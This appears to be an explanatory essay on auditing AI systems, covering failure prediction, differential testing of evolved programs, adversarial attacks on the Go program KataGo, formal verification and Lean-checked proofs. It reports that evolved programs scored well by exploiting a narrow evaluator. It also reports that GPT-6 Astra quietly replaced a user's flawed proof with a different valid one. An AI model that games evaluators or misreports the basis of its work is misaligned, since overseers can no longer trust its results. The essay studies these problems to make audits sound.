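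Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not significant.

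Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns may have been equally easy to notice, because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and all the failures came near the beginning or the end. People may not mind a machine with odd weaknesses if they can learn what they are, but an auditor rarely sees failures in an order that makes them this easy to notice.

### No level of difficulty was safe

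Researchers call the uneven ability of AI systems a jagged frontier. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty at which users could safely rely on a model. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it, and asked each question in 15 ways.

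The models generally got fewer answers right as questions became harder for humans, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But the models made errors at almost every difficulty level. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent correct even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

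Models also made errors on very hard questions. They could have avoided these by declining to answer, but newer models gave wrong answers in many cases where older ones had given no usable answer. Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether answers were correct. The only questions on which people accepted few wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are easy to check once someone has proposed a word. On hard questions, people often accepted wrong answers even though they could tell the questions were hard. Most of the participants were not experts, so a panel of loan officers might do better with loans.

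The study left out models that reason at length before answering. In a later online document, Zhou and colleagues collected similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which does reason this way. These are selected anecdotes, so they can't show how common the failures are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports error counts. It removed faulty questions from a set of fairly simple benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

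*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares models with students on 339 mathematics questions from Korea's university entrance exam, using the percentage of students who got each question wrong. With extended reasoning turned on, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4 percent, GPT-5.1 scored 93.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.6, or about 2, 23 and 42 wrong answers. For leading models like these, errors followed human difficulty only loosely. When the share of students who missed a question was 10 percentage points higher, the models' error rate was less than 4 points higher on average.

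Extra reasoning sometimes made results worse. Park and colleagues looked at the 204 questions that fewer than 60 percent of students got wrong. One open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, solved 11 of these without reasoning but failed them with it. That is only 5 percent of the 204, but it is roughly half of the about 22 questions, out of all 339, that the model solved without reasoning. The best of these models now make so few errors on school mathematics that an auditor could try dozens of easy questions and find none, which is a reason to test many easy cases rather than skip them.

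Machine ability can vary with more than the difficulty of a task. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared how well seven models could define 32 concepts and how well they could use them. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to produce one. The models' definitions were right 94 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40 percent of the time to produce an example that met given constraints. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 27 percent of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

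Mancoridis and colleagues use this to explain why exams for people can be short. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand a concept, and $f^*$ the correct way. They call a set of questions $S$ a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

No person who misunderstands the concept will answer all these questions correctly. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong. But the questions are guaranteed to catch only misunderstandings that people have, just as an auditor could determine the lending rule with ten tests only by knowing in advance that it was a cut-off.

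Their results probably overstate the contrast with people, since plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but not write one. The models they tested are also no longer current. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact failure rates. If a system can fail in ways that no person does, an exam designed for people may miss those failures.

### Letting another program predict the failures

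If people are poor at guessing where a machine will fail, a second program may do better. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes such programs, called assessors. One of them uses ratings of a question on 19 kinds of demand to estimate whether a particular language model will answer it correctly. This assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It takes about four seconds to train for each language model, and it predicted well on questions similar to those in its training data.

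That last condition limits its value to an auditor, who most needs warnings about unfamiliar cases. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictors, includes a harder test, which applies assessors trained on one set of questions to a different benchmark.

An assessor also needs to learn from examples of failure. If the bank's program agrees with the panel on all 300 test applications, the results contain none. The auditor could use failures from earlier versions of the program, if the bank kept them, but the current version may have different weaknesses.

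### A procedure for choosing cases

The bank's auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Before each test, write down what the program should decide, what it will probably decide, and how confident the prediction is.
2. Include applications that look too easy to be worth testing.
3. Take an application and change one feature at a time.
4. Draw some applications at random and keep their results separate.
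5. Treat each wrong prediction as evidence against the auditor's own idea of how the program works, and revise that idea before continuing.

The studies above don't test the whole procedure, and some parts of it have more support than others. Random sampling has a mathematical basis. Easy cases and small changes target weaknesses that researchers have measured in language models, but not in lending programs. Writing down predictions and learning from surprises are reasonable habits, but there is little direct evidence that they improve an audit.

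The auditor needs to record both the right decision and the one they expect from the strategy, because the two can differ. The instructions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) make the same distinction, asking participants to guess a model's answer even if they think it is wrong. Writing down the prediction also stops the auditor from deciding afterwards that they had expected a strange result. Vafa and colleagues had all their participants make predictions, as did Anthis and colleagues, so neither group's experiments can show whether predicting makes people better judges.

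Loan officers can quickly decide easy applications like the one from the nurse with savings, so the auditor can include many of them. These should be of different kinds, because fifty applications from similar nurses may all test the same part of the program.

Changing one feature at a time can show what a decision depends on. If the program approves an application and then rejects an identical one with a different first name, the name made the difference. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on close variants of the same instruction. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 scored 96 percent on ordinary accuracy but 88 percent when it had to succeed on all ten versions. Qwen3-32B fell from 83 percent to 40 percent.

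If GPT-5 had failed independently on each version, it would have passed all ten only about 66 percent of the time ($0.96^{10}$). Its failures must therefore have clustered on certain instructions. Auditors can use variants to find such weak spots, but they learn less about the overall failure rate from ten versions of one application than from ten applications drawn at random.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss faults that need two features at once, as Robby's digits showed. An application with 20 yes-or-no features allows 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes, which a computer can easily run. The 20 features have over a million possible combinations. The auditor has to avoid impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, because the program's answers for them may not matter.

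If a system's answers vary from run to run, the auditor should repeat the unchanged case first. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models for medical assessment, tested twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. Without repeats, an auditor could mistake this variation for the effect of a changed feature. The bank's program has no such randomness, so it doesn't need repeats.

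Random cases catch what the auditor would never think to try. They are also the only ones that can go into the sample-size calculation.

Surprises can be hard to record. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they didn't. Expertise may not prevent this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers can also expect a language model's performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. Stating confidence as a number makes surprises harder to explain away. If the auditor makes 40 predictions with 95 percent confidence each, about two should be wrong. Six or more errors would be a bad sign, because this would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the confidence were justified and the errors independent.

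The auditor should check that the expected answer is right before blaming the program or their own understanding of it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reports that on most of the benchmarks cleaned up for the study, most apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. Loan officers also make mistakes, especially on applications they consider too easy to need careful reading.

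If the surprise is real, the auditor should look for similar cases. But one absurd rejection doesn't mean the program is bad overall. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that failing a task people find easy doesn't necessarily mean performing poorly on others.

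## Search for failures instead of sampling

An auditor who chooses test cases by hand will run out of ideas or time after a few hundred. A computer can run millions and use the result of each test to choose the next. Suppose the bank's program wrongly rejects applicants who have three employers and recently moved house, and that one applicant in 50,000 fits this description. An auditor would need about 150,000 random applications for a 95 percent chance of including one. But if the program's score drops a little with each extra employer and a little more after a recent move, a search that keeps changing an application in whichever direction lowers the score could find such a case in a few dozen steps.

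The search also needs a way to detect wrong decisions without asking the loan officers every time. One solution is differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and looks for cases where one does worse. This requires knowing which of the two answers is better, but not what the best possible answer is. If a program evolved from one that a person wrote, the original is an obvious choice for the comparison.

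### Comparing an evolved program with its ancestor

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, a preprint from June, describe a tool that does this for programs that run large computer systems, for instance by deciding which machine handles which job. Language models had evolved these programs from human-written ones, much as FunSearch evolved its packing rules. Call the human program $P$ and the evolved one $P'$. On a given input, $P$ produces an answer of quality $q$ in time $t$ using memory $m$, and $P'$ produces $q'$, $t'$ and $m'$. AIchilles looks for four kinds of weakness:

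- $P'$ crashes or gives an invalid answer on an input that $P$ handles.
- $P'$ is much slower, so that $t' > F_t\,t$.
- $P'$ uses much more memory, so that $m' > F_m\,m$.
- $P'$ gives a worse answer, so that $q' < q$.

The user chooses the factors $F_t$ and $F_m$, so the number of weaknesses depends partly on how much slowness the user will tolerate.

The search works like this:

1. Find out which inputs are valid. An ordinary parser extracts the constants and default values from the evaluator's code, and a language model works out the allowed ranges and how they constrain one another. If $P$ fails on the resulting inputs, the tool revises the ranges.
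2. Take a valid input and have a language model alter it. Each kind of weakness has its own agent, a language model instructed to look only for that kind.
3. Run $P'$ on the altered input and count how often each line of its code runs. If the counts resemble those of an earlier input, drop this one.
4. Otherwise run $P$ on the same input, and record a weakness if $P'$ does worse.
5. File the input by its line counts, keeping only the input with the largest gap between the programs for each pattern of counts. Pick the next input to alter from this file.

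The first step matters because an invalid input can crash any program. In one of the tasks, for example, every language model must fit in the memory of a single graphics processor, and a search that ignored this limit would report crashes that could never happen in use. When Zhou and colleagues simply asked a language model to list the inputs, the number it found varied widely between attempts.

The separate agents and the line counts both keep the search from getting stuck on one fault. A single agent that had found one crash tended to keep producing slight variations of it. Line counts work better than measuring how different two inputs look, because very different inputs can trigger the same fault. They also show how often each line ran, which matters because many of the faults came from a loop running far too often, and a record of only which lines ran would miss that.

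### What the search found

Zhou and colleagues combined five applications with three frameworks for evolving programs (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) and two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6), and took the highest-scoring program from each of the 30 combinations. AIchilles found 49 distinct weaknesses in these programs: 25 in running time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in answer quality.

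They also ran four other methods for six hours each. One picked inputs at random, one repeatedly altered the most promising inputs, one used a standard library for generating test cases, and one was a single language-model agent with all the instructions in one prompt. All of them received the input ranges that AIchilles had worked out. The four methods found some crashes but no losses of quality. Such losses often depended on a particular combination of settings, and changing one setting at a time could hide the problem.

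The count of 49 weaknesses is approximate, because Zhou and colleagues treat two failing inputs as the same weakness if the same function in $P'$ dominated both runs. Two faults in one function therefore count once, and one fault that shows up through two functions counts twice. A language model explains each weakness, and Zhou and colleagues admit that it sometimes describes a symptom instead of the cause. But the failures themselves don't depend on the model's judgement, since both programs ran on those inputs.

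One of the applications, Prism, assigns language models to graphics processors (GPUs). The human-written rule is 45 lines long. It sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the GPU with the least pressure at that moment, where pressure is requests divided by free memory. The version that Engram evolved is 456 lines long. It tries several orders and several placement rules, then runs up to 25 rounds of testing swaps between every pair of GPUs, recalculating the pressure each time. Eight GPUs make 28 pairs and 64 make 2,016, so the work grows much faster than the number of GPUs.

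This earned a higher score because the evaluator measured placement quality on a fixed set of inputs, not the time taken to compute the placement. In use, demand can change while the program is still calculating, which leaves the cluster with an outdated placement. The extra work doesn't always give a better placement either. The program keeps a swap only if it helps immediately, so it can miss an improvement that needs two swaps when the first alone doesn't help. A 66-line version from OpenEvolve also had hidden weaknesses, so keeping the code short would not have been enough to avoid them.

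The clearest crash is in an application that balances the load inside large language models. Some of these models have many parts called experts, and the application makes extra copies of the busy ones. The human-written program assigns copies one at a time, always to the expert with the highest load per copy. The evolved program assigns them in batches of 20. For each batch, it lists up to 20 of the busiest experts and gives one copy to each expert on the list.

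With 8 experts and 288 copies, the list has only 8 entries. The program is still set to fill 20 places, so it crashes when it looks up a ninth entry. If there are 20 or more experts, the list is always long enough, so testing on such cases would never reveal the fault.

Batches also make the answers worse when nothing crashes. Suppose three experts have loads of 100, 20 and 10 and one copy each, and there are three more copies to hand out. The human-written program gives all three to the first expert, whose load per copy falls to 50, then 33, then 25. A batch of three gives one to each expert, which leaves the first with a load of 50 per copy, twice what it has under the human-written program.

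### What repair cost

Zhou and colleagues then tried to evolve programs without these weaknesses, using AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6. They first warned the language model about all four kinds of weakness in its prompt, but each kind still turned up in at least one application. So they ran AIchilles on every candidate during the search, penalised any candidate with a known weakness, and told the language model what had gone wrong.

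| Application | Human program | Evolved | Evolved with AIchilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Balancing experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Reordering data for language models | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Sending data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

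Zhou and colleagues report that the first two gains fell from 19 and 49 percent to 0 and 3.9 percent. This suggests that most of the original improvement on those tasks depended on methods that fail on other inputs. These drops don't show how much robustness reduces gains in general, because the score for balancing experts went up and the experiment covers only one framework and one language model. The rule was also strict, since a user with a small cluster might accept a placement program that is slow on huge ones.

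AIchilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but by then it was part of the evaluator. A different search, kept out of the evaluator, would be a fairer check.

### Training an opponent to find the flaw

In a game, a search for failures can work without a second program for comparison, because a loss is a clear failure. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with look-ahead. The amount of look-ahead is measured in visits, which are roughly the positions it examines before each move. With a few hundred visits, it plays far better than any human in ordinary games.

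In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network purely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. Their attacker started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. To look ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

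The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker against the patched version.

The new attacker builds a small group, gets KataGo to surround it with a large ring of stones, and captures the ring. It beat the original, unpatched KataGo in 97 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Throughout most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 percent, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture.

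The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Training it took the equivalent of about six years on one of the GPUs used, or 14 percent of the compute that went into training KataGo. But once it had found the plan, people could copy it. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that should make a professional almost unbeatable.

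### Why ordinary games had not revealed it

KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had used it to practise and to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. This is partly because large, vulnerable rings are rare. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that they arise naturally in less than 0.1 percent of games. A sample of 300 ordinary games would probably contain none.

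Strong opponents don't help much either, because they try to play good moves. A strong player has no reason to try the attacker's opening moves, which are bad and set a trap that a human opponent would see and avoid. In self-play, KataGo played against a copy of itself that misjudged the same positions. Neither side could punish a ring, so training had little chance to correct the mistake.

A match in July 2026 shows how different this is from beating KataGo at Go. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 after months of preparation, with two extra stones and a careful, territorial style. He said he couldn't be sure of winning consistently even with that advantage. Before the match, he had said that winning an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI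 KataGo 2-1*.

Wu also suggested a mechanism. To know whether a group is in danger, a player has to count the empty points next to it. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points one layer at a time, so it may add up these empty points along a chain of stones. This works on a chain with two ends, but information can circulate around a ring, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and the ring looks safer than it is. Wu found support for this explanation when he edited a position to break the ring and the misjudgement disappeared. He was a little over 70 percent confident that this kind of network, together with the shortage of examples, was the main cause.

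### Defences that held only against known attacks

Wu responded by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings in them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

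| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Different ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
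| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker almost every time, and new attacks generally needed more training or worked less well against deep look-ahead. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 percent of games when the defender had 4,096 visits, but it had used less than 5 percent as much computing power as the defender. People, however, can deal with all these rings about equally easily.

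The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation in which he blamed the type of network, which leaves the shortage of examples. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same experiments, Wu argued that fights around rings vary in so many ways that each attacker probably finds one or two gaps and misses many others. The size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and the number of empty points around each group all matter, and what KataGo learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough.

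The gift attack has a different cause but a similar history. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape that is normally harmless, because it can capture one back. In the attacker's version, a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The rule hardly ever matters, so training had put little pressure on the network to account for it.

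Both research teams suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried such methods in another two-player game. The resulting strategies were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

The same thing can happen outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a search for weaknesses in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut successful attacks on the main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new search found another weak point that accounted for most of the remaining successful attacks. A repaired strategy therefore needs a new search, not just a replay of the old failures.

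### What a search leaves open

The bank's auditor can't copy these methods directly, because the bank has no clear equivalent of losing a game. The auditor could use the old lending policy as the second program. But if the two give different decisions on an applicant, either may be wrong, and if both unfairly reject the same group, comparing them won't reveal it. AIchilles also can't report a fault that the human program shares.

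The auditor can still search for violations of simpler rules. Changing only an applicant's first name should never change the decision, and a higher income should never turn an approval into a rejection. A computer can check millions of pairs of applications against these rules without a panel. A loan officer should check that any violation it finds involves a plausible applicant.

An auditor who finds failures also learns little about how often they happen. KataGo lost 97 percent of its games against one opponent and remained superhuman against nearly everyone else. To get a rate, the auditor has to work out what the failures have in common and count how many real cases share it. For the program that crashed with 8 experts, this would mean counting the installations with fewer than 20. The rate can also change once people know about a flaw. If rejected applicants learn that a certain phrase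 gets a loan approved, many will start using it, whereas a fault that nobody is trying to exploit may stay as rare as it was.

A search that finds no failures is the hardest result to interpret. Four methods each searched for six hours and found no loss of quality in programs where AIchilles found six. Tseng and colleagues saw something similar over nine rounds. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, which could have been mistaken for evidence that those versions were safe. The attacker from round 9 later beat all of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

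If a search finds no failures, an auditor can partly test the search by planting a known fault in a copy of the program and checking whether the search finds it. If it misses the planted fault, the lack of failures found in the real program is very weak evidence that the program is sound. Finding the planted fault makes that evidence stronger, but only for faults of that kind.

### Proving that there is nothing to find

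For some small networks, an auditor can rule out failures completely using formal verification, which tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range.

Suppose a tiny network receives one number $x$, an applicant's debt compared with the average, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units and adds their outputs to get a risk score:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

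The bank rejects anyone with a score above 1.5, and the auditor wants to prove that the network rejects nobody in this range. A verifier might first bound each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to rule out a rejection. The verifier then splits the range into two cases. If $x$ is zero or more, the second unit is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. Every applicant falls under one of these cases, so the two calculations prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

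Each unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases to check, so 20 such units can require about a million cases and 300 can require about $10^{90}$. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter bounds, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A verifier may therefore run out of time before it proves the property or finds an input that breaks it, and the auditor then doesn't learn whether the property holds.

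Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tools run on hardware of equal cost, with settings that teams choose before the organisers publish the final test sets. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the competition aims to compare scalability and speed objectively, as these are still the main obstacles.

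Someone also has to define the property precisely in terms of inputs and outputs. "A higher income never turns an approval into a rejection" meets this requirement. The verifier can check it by analysing two copies of the network side by side, one for each income, though this doubles the number of units. A verifier can't check "The program treats applicants fairly" until someone defines fairness in the same terms. In image recognition, a common property is that no small change to a picture alters its label. *Position* (2025) argues that even proving this doesn't make a model secure, because an attacker can make large changes instead.

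KataGo and language models are far too large for this. The bank could use a network small enough to verify, perhaps losing some accuracy, and would then have a guarantee about income that no number of test applications could give it. Each monthly update would need a new proof, but the auditor could reuse the same written property, and the panel of loan officers would not have to judge any new cases.

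## Check the answer and the reasons the system gives

Even when a system is too large for formal verification, an auditor can sometimes check each answer as it comes out, which takes much less work. If a program reports that 2,021 isn't prime and gives the factors 43 and 47, anyone can multiply them. The factors are a certificate, which is evidence for an answer that people can check without knowing how the program found it. A wrong answer fails the check whether it came from an evolved string, a neural network or a lucky guess, and the check still works after the program's monthly updates.

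### Answers that anyone can multiply out

The evolutionary system AlphaEvolve produced a certificate of this kind in 2025. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices (grids of numbers) in the ordinary way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7 multiplications and some extra additions. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

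An older and smaller trick shows how people can check such a claim. Multiplying $a+bi$ by $c+di$ seems to need four products: $ac$, $bd$, $ad$ and $bc$. Three are enough:

$$p=ac,\qquad q=bd,\qquad r=(a+b)(c+d)$$

The real part of the answer is $p-q$ and the imaginary part is $r-p-q$. Expanding $r$ gives $ac+ad+bc+bd$, so $r-p-q$ is $ad+bc$, as it should be.

AlphaEvolve's method has the same form. Each of its 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the weights, the method is correct exactly when

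$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk} = T_{ijk}$$

for every $i$, $j$ and $k$. Here $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if entry $i$ of the first matrix times entry $j$ of the second belongs in entry $k$ of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

These equations don't show that the method is new, or that 47 products would be too few. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 products for matrices of this size. It relies on $xy$ being equal to $yx$, which is false when $x$ and $y$ are blocks of a bigger matrix, so it can't be applied recursively as Strassen's can. People had to know the literature to tell whether 48 was an advance.

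Some results can't be checked by multiplying them out, so the proof is the only thing to check. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 includes a claimed proof that multiplying two very large $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes at most about $n^{2.25}$ steps. According to Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, the proof establishes this bound without giving a method for the multiplication.

### What Lean checks

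Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. It treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "list of names" in ordinary programming, and a proof as a program that produces something of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a program that takes a proof of A and a proof of B as a pair and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks that every piece has the right type. It checks proofs thousands of lines long in the same way.

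Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because the kernel rejects bad steps even when a language model proposes them. The auditor still has to rule out a few ways around the kernel. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, an author can add new axioms, and some shortcuts rely on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so checking for these is quick.

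It is harder to decide whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative, so a formula with a minus sign may mean something different in Lean than it does on paper.

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case from a statistics project. A theorem was meant to cover processes that behave like a fair game, where the expected gain on the next round, given everything known so far, is zero. The formal version required each gain to be known before its round began. The expected value of a known gain is the gain itself, so every gain had to be zero. The kernel accepted the proof, which was valid but covered only games in which nobody wins or loses. The project's developers later fixed the statement in a change labelled as removing "vacuity".

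Careful people make such mistakes fairly often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated 50 statements into Lean by hand and reviewed them. They then had language models search for errors and checked what the models found. In 11 of the 50, the translation was wrong. In another 7, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also counts 511 corrections of this kind in FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements. One statement may need several corrections, so 511 out of 3,604 isn't quite an error rate.

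Language models can help with this review but can't yet replace it. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects and asked six models whether each pair matched. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7 percent of the time, misjudging 34 pairs. Always answering "no match" would have scored 56 percent. Qiu and colleagues looked for cases in the records of past repairs, so that share of mismatches isn't typical of Lean projects. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference answers, and people reviewed the ones it was unsure about, so the scores partly measure agreement with another OpenAI model.

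Reviewing a statement is still far less work than reviewing a proof. Qiu and colleagues mention a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 definitions and results, of which a tool selected 14 for people to read. On Lean's public leaderboard, reviewers likewise look carefully at each new problem before accepting it, and a program checks the solutions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Scientific American reported complaints from experts that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. Lean's kernel can't detect missing citations because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

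The October release was much larger, and most of it had no such proof. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) repeats OpenAI's own figure that roughly 42 percent of the main results had Lean formalisations. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

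Three withdrawals out of 722 would be a rate of 0.4 percent, but this figure isn't very informative, because nobody knows how many of the manuscripts an expert had read by then. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was verified in Lean. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof. Xie surveyed 38 of the families, chosen because their problems are famous, and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result. Xie relied on AI readings for the first pass and didn't run Lean on any of the 38.

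*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a tool that automatically checks ordinary written proofs. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error affecting three places in a draft on the Manin constant in number theory, after twelve rounds of checking by leading language models had found nothing wrong. These examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often the tool misses errors or raises false alarms. Still, the second case shows that a dozen clean AI reviews are weaker evidence than they seem, presumably because similar models tend to miss the same things.

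Even a complete Lean proof leaves a gap when a written paper comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a toy example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0 \quad\text{for } x\ge -1$$

and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the right factors are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Astra returned a proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. The statement is true and has a valid proof, and the argument the user wrote is still wrong.

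Their explanation is that a model translating a written argument into Lean uses it as a guide and revises the code until the kernel accepts it. The only check is whether the code proves the statement, so the code can differ from the paper without detection. If the paper contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of departure in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. To bound a function's derivatives up to order $m$, a lemma in the paper uses derivatives of another function up to order $m+4$. The corresponding Lean code needs them up to order $m+5$, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not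 add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem would hold, but the paper would still need ordinary review.

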